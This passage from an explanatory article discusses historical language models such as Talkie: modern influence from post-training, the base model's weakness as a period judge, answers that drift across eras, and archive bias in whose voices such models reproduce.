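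Other developers try to keep modern influence out of their models. Göttlich and colleagues train only on text from before the cutoff, and cite the philosopher R. G. Collingwood on the importance of reimagining past thought. Levine and colleagues see Claude's influence on Talkie as a problem to solve, so they want historical base models to take over as judges.

Talkie's base model is not yet good enough to act as the judge. A program can use a base model as a judge by checking which of several answers the model rates most probable. When *Chronologic* tested Talkie this way on passages and lines of dialogue, Talkie rated the genuine text above the wrong answers only 24.9% of the time, which is close to guessing. Even with a much better period judge, people in 2026 would still write the prompts and decide when the conversation was good enough.

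The argument from Gadamer is convincing about modern influence in general, but much less so about chatbot phrasing. Although no one in 1914 was answering questions from 2026, many people answered strangers' questions in newspaper columns and letters, without bullet points or lists of follow-up topics. A model could learn to reply as they did. It might need to deal with unfamiliar ideas or words because its questioner is modern, but that doesn't explain why it would use chatbot phrases such as "Great question!"

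The argument is also weak when nobody needs to converse with the model. Underwood and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher takes advice from a 1910 conduct book and measures how the probability a model assigns to each statement changes with the stated date, country and genre. A base model can do this without conversational training. Talkie's base model did best on the benchmark's probability tests, but Underwood and colleagues say that no model they tested is yet reliable enough for such an experiment.

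### A voice from no particular year

A model with no modern influence might still not represent its cutoff year. In Res Obscura, Benjamin Breen calls Talkie a "free-floating" index of ideas from across the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When asked who was president of the United States, it gave answers that would pass a test for modern phrasing but fit different years. It sometimes named Herbert Hoover, which fits 1930. Another time it named James Buchanan and said that Abraham Lincoln was expected to succeed him, which fits 1860.

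The wording of a prompt can change which period the model's output resembles. Breen found that a request for a poem with "Discoveries" capitalised produced rhyming verse in the style of Tennyson, while a more modern request produced something closer to the 1920s. A test that uses only one style of prompt therefore covers only part of the model's range. A user who wants the views of 1930 would need to state the date and check that the answers fit it.

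Breen also thinks the books used in post-training, such as the 1859 etiquette manual, made Talkie's conversational style more Victorian, though the base model contains plenty of information about the 1920s. He suggests that training the same base model on court testimony would produce a quite different character. People today chose the manuals, and their choice shaped Talkie's conversational style without adding any modern words.

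The surviving books limit whose voices a model can reproduce. When Breen asked 70 instances of Talkie about their profession, age and home, most answered as men, and a surprising number said they lived in London. Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that such models reproduce the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate the minds or populations of the past. Literacy, genre and preservation have biased those archives, in Poibeau's account, which separates claims about texts, discourse and whole populations. A low leakage rate can help support a claim about how printed manuals addressed their readers, but a claim about what most people believed in 1910 would need other evidence, even if every sentence the model wrote could have appeared in a book of that year.
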